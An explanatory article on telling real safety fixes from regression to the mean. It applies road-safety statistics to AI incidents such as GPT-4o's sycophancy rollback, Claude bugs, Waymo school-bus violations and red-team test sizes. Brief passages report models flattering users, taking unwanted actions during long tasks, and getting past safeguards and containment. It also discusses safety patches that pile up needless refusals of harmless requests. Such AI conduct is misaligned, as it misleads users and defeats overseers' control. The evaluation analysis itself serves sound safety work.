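Sometimes a developer can't test a frozen copy of the system from before the fix. The product may run on a supplier's model that has since been withdrawn, or the developer may care about live incidents that no offline test reproduces, when every user already has the fix. The developer then has to estimate from existing records what would have happened without the fix. Road engineers face the same problem, because they usually install a speed camera after several years with many crashes and rarely leave a similar site without one for comparison.

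### Shrinking a bad quarter toward similar products

Ezra Hauer developed the usual solution in road safety, which applies the empirical Bayes method. The Norwegian transport research institute TØI (2007) considered it the state of the art for identifying dangerous stretches of road. The method uses shrinkage, which pulls an extreme estimate toward a group average, more strongly the less reliable the estimate is.

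Suppose similar products average μ incidents a quarter, and one product had x incidents in the quarter before its fix. The expected number in the next quarter, without the fix, is

wμ + (1 − w)x, where w = φ ÷ (φ + μ)

Here φ (phi, unrelated to the φ(z) in the threshold formula) measures how alike the products are:

φ = μ² ÷ variance of the products' true rates

A product's true rate here is its long-run average number of incidents per quarter. If the products have nearly the same true rate, φ is large, w is close to 1, and each product's estimate stays near the group's average. If their true rates differ widely, φ is small and each estimate stays near the product's own record.

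The weight w comes from splitting the variance of the counts into luck and differences between products. Incidents that occur independently at a steady rate follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so luck contributes μ. Differences between products contribute μ² ÷ φ, which is μ ÷ (φ + μ), or 1 − w, of the total. This share is the reliability, so the estimate is the earlier retest forecast applied to counts.

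Suppose similar products average four incidents a quarter, φ is also 4, and one product had 12 incidents in the quarter before its fix. Then w is 0.5, and the expected number without a fix is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12, or 8. If the product has seven incidents in the quarter after the fix, that is 12.5 per cent fewer than expected. Comparing seven with the original 12 would overstate the reduction as 42 per cent.

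Even the 12.5 per cent is probably luck. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution (the skewed curve the method normally uses), a product whose fix did nothing would have seven or fewer incidents in a quarter about 48 per cent of the time. It would have two or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time, so a single quarter would need a count that low to be good evidence that the fix worked.

The result also depends heavily on φ. The table shows this for the same group average of four, 12 incidents before the fix and seven after it.

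| φ | Standard deviation of true rates | Expected incidents without a fix | Apparent effect of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10.4 | Fall of 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.0 | Fall of 12.5% |
| 16 | 1 | 5.6 | Rise of 25% |

The calculation assumes the product was used the same amount in both quarters. If use grew by half, the expected number of incidents would be 12, and seven would be 42 per cent fewer than expected.

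A longer record of the product makes the estimate depend less on the group. With n earlier quarters, x becomes their average and the weight becomes φ ÷ (φ + nμ). If the product had five, four and six incidents in the three quarters before the one with 12, its average is 6.75 and w falls to 0.2. The expected number is then 6.2, slightly fewer than the seven incidents after the fix.

### Speed cameras and the shortage of similar chatbots

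*Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) reports a University of Liverpool study in which accidents fell by 50 per cent after speed cameras were installed. An empirical Bayes correction, which predicted each site's average from features such as road type and traffic level, reduced the estimated fall to 19 per cent. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* gives similar figures from an evaluation of Britain's national camera programme, where the correction reduced the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions from 50 to 20 per cent. That correction covered a small group of sites that may not represent the rest, and the two accounts may not be independent.

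Speed cameras still seem to prevent accidents after correcting for regression to the mean. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) examined 223 cameras in Norway and found 22 per cent fewer injury crashes nearby, after allowing for regression to the mean, trends, traffic and changes in speed limits. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) estimated that mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York had cut casualties by 36 per cent, also after correction. But official figures can go uncorrected for years. Transport Scotland acknowledged that its annual bulletin, which covered more than 400 sites, had compared a three-year baseline with the latest three years without allowing for trend or regression to the mean.

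Road engineers struggle to find good matches even with thousands of junctions to compare. *Empirical Bayes approach to the estimation of "unsafety"* lists three weaknesses in the older form of the method. It needs a very large group of similar sites, the choice of group is partly arbitrary, and the sites in it usually don't share all the features of the one under study. The paper instead proposes a regression model, a fitted equation that predicts the average and the variance from a site's features. An AI developer could try to predict incidents from a product's number of users, languages and tools, but there are far fewer widely used chatbots than road junctions.

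φ is hard to estimate from only a few products. Suppose the developer has counts for only six similar products, and the true average is still four and the true φ still 4. Roughly a quarter of the time, the six counts will vary no more than expected from chance alone. The developer would then conclude that all products have the same true rate, set w to 1 and expect four incidents without a fix. Seven incidents with the fix would look like a rise of 75 per cent.

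The choice of group can also make the fix look more effective than it was. A developer that draws its group from news reports will miss products that had no incidents worth reporting. If this raises the group's average from four to eight and φ stays at 4, the expected number of incidents without a fix rises to 10.7, and the same seven incidents look like a fall of about a third.

For rare and severe incidents, the correction works but gives almost no evidence about the fix. Suppose similar products average one such incident in five years, or 0.05 a quarter, and φ is 1. For a product that has just had one, the expected number in the next quarter is about 0.095, so the chance of a quarter with no incident is about 91 per cent even if the fix does nothing. If the true rate is constant and the fix does nothing, the chance of an unbroken run without incidents falls below 5 per cent only after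 about 73 quarters, or 18 years.

### Connecticut's crackdown on speeding

If no good comparison group exists, a developer can look at the product's own history. The classic example comes from Connecticut, where 324 people died in road accidents in 1955, a record for the decade. That December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for at least 30 days. In 1956, 284 people died, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving 40 lives.

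Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, pointed out that the high death toll of 1955 had probably caused the crackdown. A governor is most likely to act after an exceptionally bad year, whereas the timing of a tornado doesn't depend on earlier figures. The fall of 40 deaths could also have been due to chance. If deaths occurred independently at a constant rate, two years would differ by at least 40 about one time in ten.

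Campbell and Ross therefore plotted deaths for the five years before the crackdown and the four years after it, a design called an interrupted time series. The rise from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice as large as the fall in 1956. Deaths had also risen by more than 40 in 1953, and the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958 were almost as large as the 1956 fall. The fall that Ribicoff celebrated was thus ordinary for a series that varied so much from year to year. But deaths didn't rise in any year from 1956 to 1959, which was a change from the earlier pattern.

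They then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, using deaths per 100,000 people. All five states improved in 1956. Rhode Island, which had no crackdown but whose deaths had also jumped in 1955, improved more than Connecticut. On the 1956 figures alone, the crackdown would have looked useless. But Rhode Island's rate rose in each of the next three years while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the other four states combined grew steadily. Regression to the mean can explain the fall in 1956, but it can't plausibly explain a gap that was still widening three years later.

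The statistical tests were less clear. The most powerful test in Glass's *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* compared the size of the effect in Connecticut with its size in the other states. Campbell and Ross reported that chance would produce a difference that large, in that direction, 5 to 7 per cent of the time. They added that even a significant result wouldn't have ruled out regression to the mean, and concluded that the crackdown may have worked but the evidence didn't prove it.

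Other records showed that the state had clearly enforced the crackdown. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. But convictions for driving while suspended also rose, from almost none to 4 to 6 per cent of suspensions, and courts acquitted more of the drivers accused of speeding. A developer can run similar checks on a filter by counting how often it blocks a request and how often users then reword the request and succeed.

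Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, rank the interrupted time series among the most powerful designs that don't assign treatment at random, especially with additions such as a comparison group. In one of their examples, the trend in road deaths changed in San Diego and Arizona around the time of new driving laws, but not in El Paso, where the law had not changed.

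### Short records and changing models

The Connecticut analysis used nine years of deaths, all counted the same way. An AI developer may replace its model every few months, and each replacement can shift the failure rate for reasons unrelated to the fix. Suppose the chatbot that averages eight failures in 200 weekly tests has eight weeks of results between its last update and the fix, and another eight before the next update. The developer could then reliably detect a fix only if it removed about half of the failures or more. With a year of results before and after the fix, the developer could detect a reduction of about a fifth.

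Leaving the incident week out of the baseline can make the baseline too low. If the developer ships a fix as soon as the weekly count reaches 12, every other week since the last fix had a count below 12. Those weeks average about 7.4 failures when the true average is eight, so a fix that does nothing would look slightly harmful. Including the incident week can make the baseline too high if the record is short. A safer baseline is a period chosen in advance, with every week in it counted.

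Campbell and Ross also warned that a reform often brings new record-keeping. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from the local police. An AI company that responds to an incident by adding monitoring will similarly find more failures, and its fix may appear to have caused them.

Comparison series can mislead too, because the fix or the incident that prompted it may also affect them. Connecticut's crackdown on speeding may have slowed drivers in neighbouring states, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. If a widely reported jailbreak leads several companies to patch their chatbots in the same week, a rival's chatbot no longer shows what would have happened without a patch.

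### Control charts

A control chart helps a developer decide whether a bad result calls for a fix, whereas the first two methods judge a fix already made. The American statistician Walter Shewhart distinguished chance causes, which produce a process's routine variation, from assignable causes, which produce exceptional results. A control chart plots results in order between limits that usually lie three standard deviations either side of the average. If a point falls outside the limits, the developer looks for a specific cause. Points inside them don't justify a special response, although the whole process may still need improvement.

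For the chatbot that averages eight failures in 200, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the upper limit is 16.3. The bad Monday's 14 failures are below that limit. An unchanged chatbot would reach 17 failures about once every 330 weeks, or six years, but it would reach the earlier threshold of 12 about once every nine weeks.

W. Edwards Deming, who spread Shewhart's ideas in industry, showed that adjusting a stable process after every deviation makes it worse. Suppose an operator corrects a machine after each result by exactly the size of the miss. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the independent chance errors in three successive results, each with variance σ².

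1. The machine starts on target, and the first result misses by e₁. The operator moves the setting by −e₁.
2. The second result misses by e₂ − e₁. The operator moves the setting by the opposite of that miss, from −e₁ to −e₂.
3. The third result misses by e₃ − e₂, and the pattern continues.

From the second result onward, each miss is the difference between two independent errors. As with the difference between two trained models, the variances add, so the variance of the results is

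σ² + σ² = 2σ²

If the operator corrects only a share k of each miss, the variance settles at 2σ² ÷ (2 − k), so correcting half of each miss still raises the variance by a third. This holds when the errors are independent and the process is stable. If the machine had drifted off target, adjusting it would be right.

Suppose the chatbot has a filter with adjustable strictness. The developer tightens it after every bad week and loosens it after every good one, each time by enough to cancel that week's deviation. These adjustments raise the standard deviation of the weekly failure count from about 2.8 to 3.9. They also produce more alarms, because weeks with 14 or more failures now happen about once in 12 weeks instead of about once in 32.

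### Patches that accumulate

Developers may be less willing to loosen a safety filter than to tighten it, in which case patching shifts the average as well as the variance. Suppose each patch makes the chatbot wrongly refuse another 0.5 per cent of harmless requests and prevents no harmful answers. A developer that patches whenever the weekly count of failures reaches 12 will ship five or six patches a year, which raises the rate of wrongful refusals by about 2.8 percentage points a year. A developer that waits for 17 failures in a week will ship about one patch every six years.

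The difference is larger on a dashboard with 20 independent categories. If an alarm goes off whenever any category reaches 14 failures, the developer will ship about 24 patches a year. If each patch blocks a different set of harmless requests, needless refusals rise by about 12 points. A limit of 17 would still produce about three false alarms a year, raising needless refusals by about 1.5 points. That limit is three standard deviations, which is reasonable for one chart but too low when 20 are watched together.

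A developer could easily miss the harm to ordinary users unless it also tracked how often the model refused harmless requests. Real patches may prevent some failures, and a developer might reasonably accept many wrong refusals to prevent one serious harm. But it can't weigh the harm prevented against the wrong refusals if it mistakes the failure rate's return to normal for an effect of the patch.

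### Incidents without a stable average

A control chart assumes that most results come from one stable process, and incident records may not fit this assumption. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), a post on a software engineering blog, charted how long the internet company Cloudflare took to resolve 591 incidents in 2025. Several points lay far above the upper limit. The longest incident, which Cloudflare had classed as minor, lasted about 18 days, while the longest critical one lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes. These durations come from a public status page, so they may not match how long customers were affected.

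Shewhart would advise removing the causes of the exceptional results first and then reducing the routine variation. Surfing Complexity gives reasons to doubt that this can work for incidents. Its earlier post *TTR* (2024) defines an incident as a system going out of control, and the failures that remain in a mature system tend to be new and complicated. The same may be true of AI incidents if each one involves a new jailbreak or a new tool. But this argument is stronger against charting how long incidents last than against charting weekly failures on a fixed test.

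Engineers often judge changes to their incident response by mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average duration of an incident. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (site reliability engineering), Davidovič used simulations at Google to test whether MTTR can show an improvement. The data came from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents (Nash 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*).

Davidovič repeatedly drew two groups of incidents from the same records and compared their average durations (MTTR). Even with no change to the durations, many simulations showed a much shorter or much longer MTTR. Davidovič then shortened the incidents in one group, as a useful new product would, but MTTR still got worse in 38, 40 and 20 per cent of the simulations for the three companies. Arnott's *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes these figures from Davidovič's report. Nash's *Rethinking Reliability*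 (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, in which the average got worse about a third of the time.

Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so a month's average depends mainly on whether it includes one of the long ones. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) illustrates this with simulated incidents drawn from a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Each month had 25 incidents, and the true average was always 15 minutes. The monthly average jumped to about 12 minutes in the third month, then declined to under five by the eighth. An engineer could easily have mistaken this for five months of steady improvement.

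The power law in that simulation has infinite variance. The usual control limits and margins of error don't apply to such data because they depend on a standard deviation, and the sample standard deviation never converges as the sample grows. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with the average number of people harmed per incident if a few incidents account for most of the harm.

Nash recommends studying near misses, in which something went wrong without becoming a full incident. For a chatbot, these might include dangerous answers that a second filter caught before the user saw them. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they can reveal a change sooner, but only if the two have the same causes. Otherwise, a fix could reduce near misses and leave disasters as likely as before.

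### The cost of waiting for a clear signal

Limits that prevent false alarms also delay the detection of real changes. If the chatbot's true failure rate doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, the weekly count has about a 43 per cent chance of reaching 17, so the chart will take a little over two weeks on average to signal the change. If the rate rises to 6 per cent, the average wait is about 11 weeks, during which people keep receiving the extra harmful answers.

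A chart is even less useful for very rare events. If an incident happens on average once in five years, the upper limit is usually about 0.7 incidents a quarter, so the chart would signal after every incident, even if the rate had not changed. A developer whose chatbot has just encouraged a suicide should investigate immediately in any case, because more people may die before there is evidence that the risk has increased.

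A developer that can't wait for clear evidence can ship an emergency patch with an expiry date and keep it only if later evidence shows a benefit that justifies the needless refusals it causes. If the harm is severe, the developer may renew the patch on weak evidence, since removing a patch that works could lead to a death.

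## Telling a removed cause from a return to normal in real AI incidents

A developer can sometimes show that a fix worked without a control group or years of records. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer every time someone types a particular sentence, and never does so once the developer switches on a filter, the filter stopped it. Regression to the mean can explain a recovery only if chance helped produce the incident, and chance plays almost no part in a failure that happens every time.

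### Signs that a fix removed the cause

Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for an improvement if the developer knows what causes the failure and can trigger it on demand, stop it by applying the fix, and bring it back by removing the fix.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a prompt in 20 attempts out of 20, and then, after a fix, gives 20 harmless answers to the same prompt. Its true failure rate on that prompt was at least 86 per cent before the fix and is at most 14 per cent after it, each with 95 per cent confidence, so luck can't plausibly account for the difference.

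Switching the fix on and off helps when failures are less regular. The developer might run a prompt ten times in a closed test environment, with the fix active in five attempts chosen at random. If five attempts fail, and they are the five without the fix, the probability of that match would be only 1 in 252 if the fix did nothing.

Knowing the cause lets the developer make predictions. If one faulty server caused the bad answers, they should come from that server and not from others, and a healthy server given the same fault should start producing them too. A cause that somebody names afterwards without checking such predictions is weaker evidence, because there is nearly always some recent change to blame.

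Even if the fix passes all these checks, they cover only one fault. A reworded prompt may still produce the harmful answer, and other causes may lead to the same kind of failure.

Regression to the mean is a serious possibility if the failure comes and goes, nobody can reproduce it, and the only evidence for the fix is that the failure hasn't happened again.

### The arithmetic of quiet periods

If incidents occur independently at a steady average of one every m months, the chance of none in t months is e^(−t/m). The table shows this for a system that averages one incident every four months.

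| Months without an incident | Chance if the fix did nothing | Chance if the fix halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 78% |
| 4 | 37% | 61% |
| 8 | 14% | 37% |
| 12 | 5% | 22% |

Two quiet months are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely after a fix that halved the rate as after one that did nothing, and even a complete cure would make them only 1.6 times as likely. A developer that initially thought a cure and no effect equally likely should now put the chance of a cure at about 62 per cent.

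A bad stretch before a fix makes the quiet period afterwards look like stronger evidence for the fix than it is. Suppose the same system has three incidents in two months, which happens by chance in about one two-month period in 70, and the developer responds with a fix. If the developer takes those two months as the baseline, it will expect three more incidents in the next two and calculate only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, when the real chance is still 61 per cent.

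Clean test results follow almost the same arithmetic. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of failing, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the earlier screenshot example, the request produces a shocking answer one time in 50. An engineer needs about 150 harmless answers in a row to rule out a rate that high and so show any improvement. A clean run of 50 would only put the rate below about 6 per cent, and it was already 2 per cent before the fix.

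### What a clean red-team test can prove

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57 per cent. But a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would get a perfect score 59.4 per cent of the time.

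Kaur measures the strength of a clean test result by how much more likely it is from a safer model than from a more dangerous one. If a fix may have halved a failure rate of 1 per cent, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the fix worked as if it did nothing. If the original rate was one in 1,000, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely. Clean tests are therefore much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. To keep the chance of missing a failure below 5 per cent, a test needs 299 prompts if the failure rate is 1 per cent, but 29,956 if it is one in 10,000.

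These figures assume independent prompts. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × correlation

where m is the number of prompts in each family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. A clean test also says nothing about kinds of request that it leaves out. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled real users' queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, so real attacks may be closer to the benchmarks.

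Reproducing a failure before fixing it makes the later test far more informative. Suppose a red-team procedure succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a faulty model and 10 per cent of the time against a sound one. One failed attempt then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries. If the procedure succeeded equally often against both models, it would provide no evidence. To learn the 90 per cent figure, the developer has to run the procedure on a model known to have the fault, such as a frozen copy. A series of 100 prompts, each adapted to the last answer, counts as only one attempt.

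### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

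ChatGPT users had the old version of GPT‑4o, then an update that was noticeably more flattering, then the old version again after a rollback. The fault therefore arrived with the update, which the rollback removed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Across that many conversations, chance variation in the answers could not make a model noticeably more flattering for several days. Regression to the mean is therefore a poor explanation for the recovery, although complaints would probably have faded anyway as public interest waned.

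OpenAI published no sycophancy rate from before or after the rollback. Its launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI said the new system prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm, but the prompt was in place for only about a day before the rollback, so we can't tell from that statement how much it helped.

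The rollback also leaves it unclear which changes in the update caused the problem. OpenAI suspected a combination of several, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but restoring the old model removed them all at once. To find out which ones mattered, OpenAI would need to train models with and without each change, using several seeds for each version.

### Three Claude faults that looked like noise

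Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first made the opposite error. Users complained of worse answers in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the problem initially looked like normal variation. Three bugs in the systems that run the models were causing it, and in the worst hour they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

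Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, reports that one bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. Another lasted from 26 August to 5 September.

A serious fault can be hard to see in an average if it affects few requests. Suppose a chatbot gives poor answers to 10 per cent of requests, and a bug on one server spoils half of the answers there that would otherwise be good. If that server handles 1 per cent of requests, the overall rate of poor answers rises only to 10.45 per cent. An engineer would need about 70,000 requests from before the bug and as many from after it began to detect the change four times out of five. If the server handles 16 per cent of requests, about 350 from each period would be enough. An engineer who could separate the affected requests would be comparing 10 per cent with 55 per cent, and would need fewer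 than 20 from each period.

On 12 September Anthropic reported that it had found the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each, and that it saw no ongoing issues. It closed the incident five days later. The log contains no measure of quality before or after the fixes, and five days without reported problems would by themselves be weak evidence that the fixes worked. Finding and removing specific bugs is much stronger evidence, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to those bugs alone.

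The log also shows that removing one cause can leave others in place. On 9 September Anthropic listed two bugs as resolved while it was still investigating complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug, and it eventually counted three bugs in all.

### Safer replies in sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65 to 80 per cent less common. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, which is a better choice than an unusually bad week.

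The estimates from live use are hard to check because OpenAI gives no counts or margins of error. It warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the results. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one in 10,000 messages. Suppose a detector catches all of them and wrongly flags one other message in 10,000. Half of the flagged messages are then false alarms, and the chatbot's replies to those are nearly always fine. If a new detector wrongly flags three in 10,000 instead, the share of flagged messages that get bad replies halves, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

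Developers often omit the counts behind their harm rates. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has firmer evidence from fixed tests. OpenAI created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health and ran both the August model and the updated one on them. The table converts the published scores into rates of unsafe replies.

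| Category | August model | October model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Average of nine other categories | 19.6% | 14.6% | 26% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Rerunning the August model removes the effect of unlucky answers, but any replacement still has an advantage on prompts chosen because an earlier model failed them. The average unsafe rate in the nine other categories, such as extremism and harassment, fell by 5.0 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much would have changed anyway. The two self-harm rates fell by 5.9 and 8.5 points, not much more than that average. The rates for mental health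 and emotional reliance fell by 65 and 47 points, far more than would have happened anyway.

OpenAI may have built the new tests around the August model's own mistakes, so they could exaggerate the improvement more than the older tests, which existed before that model's release. But the October model was no better at answering factual questions, with accuracy of 44 per cent against the August model's 46, so it had not improved at everything.

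OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate more than 1,800 replies, which gave a check that didn't depend on an automated judge. The clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. We can't compare these percentages directly with the 65 to 80 per cent from live use, because the live-use figures compare the updated model with the August GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o.

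### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars are programmed not to obstruct buses, and after the change some that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

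Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At the same rate, there would have been about five more in the 23 days between the end of the update and the recall report, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than 1 per cent. That is fairly good evidence that the update reduced this fault, but the baseline is a bad stretch. If the true rate was half as high, the chance of seeing none rises to 7 per cent. The 23 days also included the Thanksgiving holiday, and Waymo decided which citations belonged to the fault.

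Violations as a whole continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by 20 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo wrote to reassure it about software updates on 5 November. But the update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still without it.

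A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* concluded from a violation on 1 December that the changes had not solved the problem. One violation after the update shows that it didn't prevent all of them, but it may still have prevented some. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's total had reached 23 by late January. Four more violations in about nine weeks is a slower pace than before, but the winter holidays and regression to the mean could explain the slowdown as well as the update could.

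At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. Even a perfect repair of the recalled fault would not have prevented this. But a company could avoid admitting that a fix had failed by assigning every later failure to a new cause, so it should report total violations as well as violations from the cause it fixed.

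In November NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA knew of had occurred after Waymo finished the update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March 2026.

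Most of the violations could have come after the update even if it reduced their rate, because that period was much longer. If the violations began in mid-September 2025, there were about nine weeks of them before the update was complete, and about 35 school weeks in the following year. At a constant weekly rate, 80 per cent of the violations would have come afterwards. If the true share was 60 per cent, the weekly rate fell by about 61 per cent. The weekly rate also depends on the distance driven. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, and if that distance later doubled, an unchanged fault would have produced twice as many violations a week.

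When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school-bus fault had caused no collisions, according to Waymo's recall report, so crash figures couldn't show whether the update had made the fault less frequent.

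The company also says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Schools were open for only about five of those seven and a half months. If citations had averaged one every two school months, there would be an 8 per cent chance of none in five. Citations would also stop if the cars avoided schools at pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin and Atlanta districts had requested. The citation count also leaves out any violation that nobody reported to the police.

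### Incident reports in 2026

More recent disclosures describe failures in detail but give less detail on whether the fixes worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model that had taken unwanted actions during long tasks. OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity.

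According to a footnote, the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour each time. Running the recreated situations both with and without the new safeguards would have shown how much of the misbehaviour had disappeared by chance. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Without the earlier rate of such evasions, a reader can't tell whether several weeks without one was unusual.

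OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models got past containment again soon after a first repair. It also reports that, in later tests, models behaved very differently with standard safeguards than without them.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the company's new deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. They give no failure rates from before and after any fix. Twelve business days is long enough to describe a failure but often too short to judge whether a fix worked. If a failure occurs every four months on average, there is an 87 per cent chance that 12 business days will pass without one even if nothing has changed. A developer could publish the failure promptly and report on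 the fix later.

With-and-without tests can also measure a fix's side effects. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's everyday replies with and without safety summaries, a feature for recognising risk that builds up over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between them. That suggests the feature did little harm to ordinary conversations, but the comparison doesn't show how much it improved dangerous ones.

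### Acting before the evidence is in

A developer that is too quick to attribute improvements to luck can discard a fix that works. Suppose a fix halves a failure rate of 1 per cent, and the developer compares the old and new models on 520 prompts each. Kaur calculates that the test would detect the improvement only about 23 per cent of the time. A developer that treated every inconclusive result as proof of failure would reject this fix about three times in four. The developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

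Waiting for that much evidence can also be wrong. Kaur gives a rule that weighs the harm from each mistake. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are below one in 100. Even a small chance of serious harm therefore justifies an emergency repair or a withdrawal before anyone has shown that either will help.

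Given the same costs, the developer needs much stronger evidence before declaring the problem solved. Starting from even odds that the model is still dangerous, a clean result would have to be 100 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. For the earlier fault that causes an incident every four months, and a fix that either cures it or does nothing, it would take about 18 months without an incident to meet that standard with no other evidence. Two months without an incident are only 1.6 times as likely if the fix worked as if it did nothing.

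OpenAI was right to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, even though it had no figure for how often the model was sycophantic. Waymo likewise decided on 30 October to send out its software change while it was only beginning to study how dangerous the fault was. Acting before the study was finished was sensible because children were crossing in front of the buses. But Waymo's letter reassuring the Austin school district was dated 5 November, the day the update began to reach its cars, so whatever its own tests had shown, it had almost no record of how the updated cars behaved around real school buses.
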